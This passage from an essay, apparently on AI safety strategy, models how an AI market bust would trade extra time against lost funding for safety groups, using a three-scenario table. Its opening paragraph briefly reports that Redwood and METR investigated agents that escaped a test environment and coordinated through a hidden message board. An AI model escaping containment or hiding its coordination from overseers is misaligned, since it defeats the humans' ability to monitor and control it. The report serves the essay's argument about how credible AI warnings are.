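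Warnings about AI depend less on the industry's promises now that there have been real incidents. Redwood and METR, for example, investigated agents that had escaped a test environment and coordinated through a hidden message board. A fall in share prices wouldn't weaken that evidence, but it would make predictions that AGI was only a year or two away less credible, especially if the bust followed a visible stall in capability.

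### More time but less money

Suppose safety groups do one unit of work for each unit of money they spend, and a two-year bust delays a distant milestone by 1.4 years. The table compares how much safety work they would finish before AI reached the milestone.

| Situation | Work without a bust | Work with a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone four years away; spending of 1 a year halves during the bust | 4 | 4.4 |
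| Milestone four years away; spending starts at 1 and normally doubles each year, but stays at 1 during the bust and for a year afterwards | 15 | 12.2 |
| Milestone two years away and not delayed; spending of 1 a year halves | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, the extra time more than makes up for the lost money. Spending would have to fall by over 70% during the bust for safety groups to do less total work than they would have without a bust. The second case is closer to the situation in 2026, when funders expected to give much more than they had the year before. Its result depends on how quickly donations recover. If spending doubled in the first year after the bust, safety groups would do 22.4 units of work, more than without a bust. The third case applies if advanced AI is so close that labs already have most of the chips they need to build it.

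Money is an imperfect measure of safety work. Some research depends on a few experts thinking for a long time, and more money wouldn't speed it up much, so a delay could be more valuable than the table suggests. Other research requires access to the latest models, which labs might restrict to save compute.

How long the bust lasts matters for the same reason. A crash that ended within six months would barely affect the supply of chips, but a charity with three months of savings might close before it ended.
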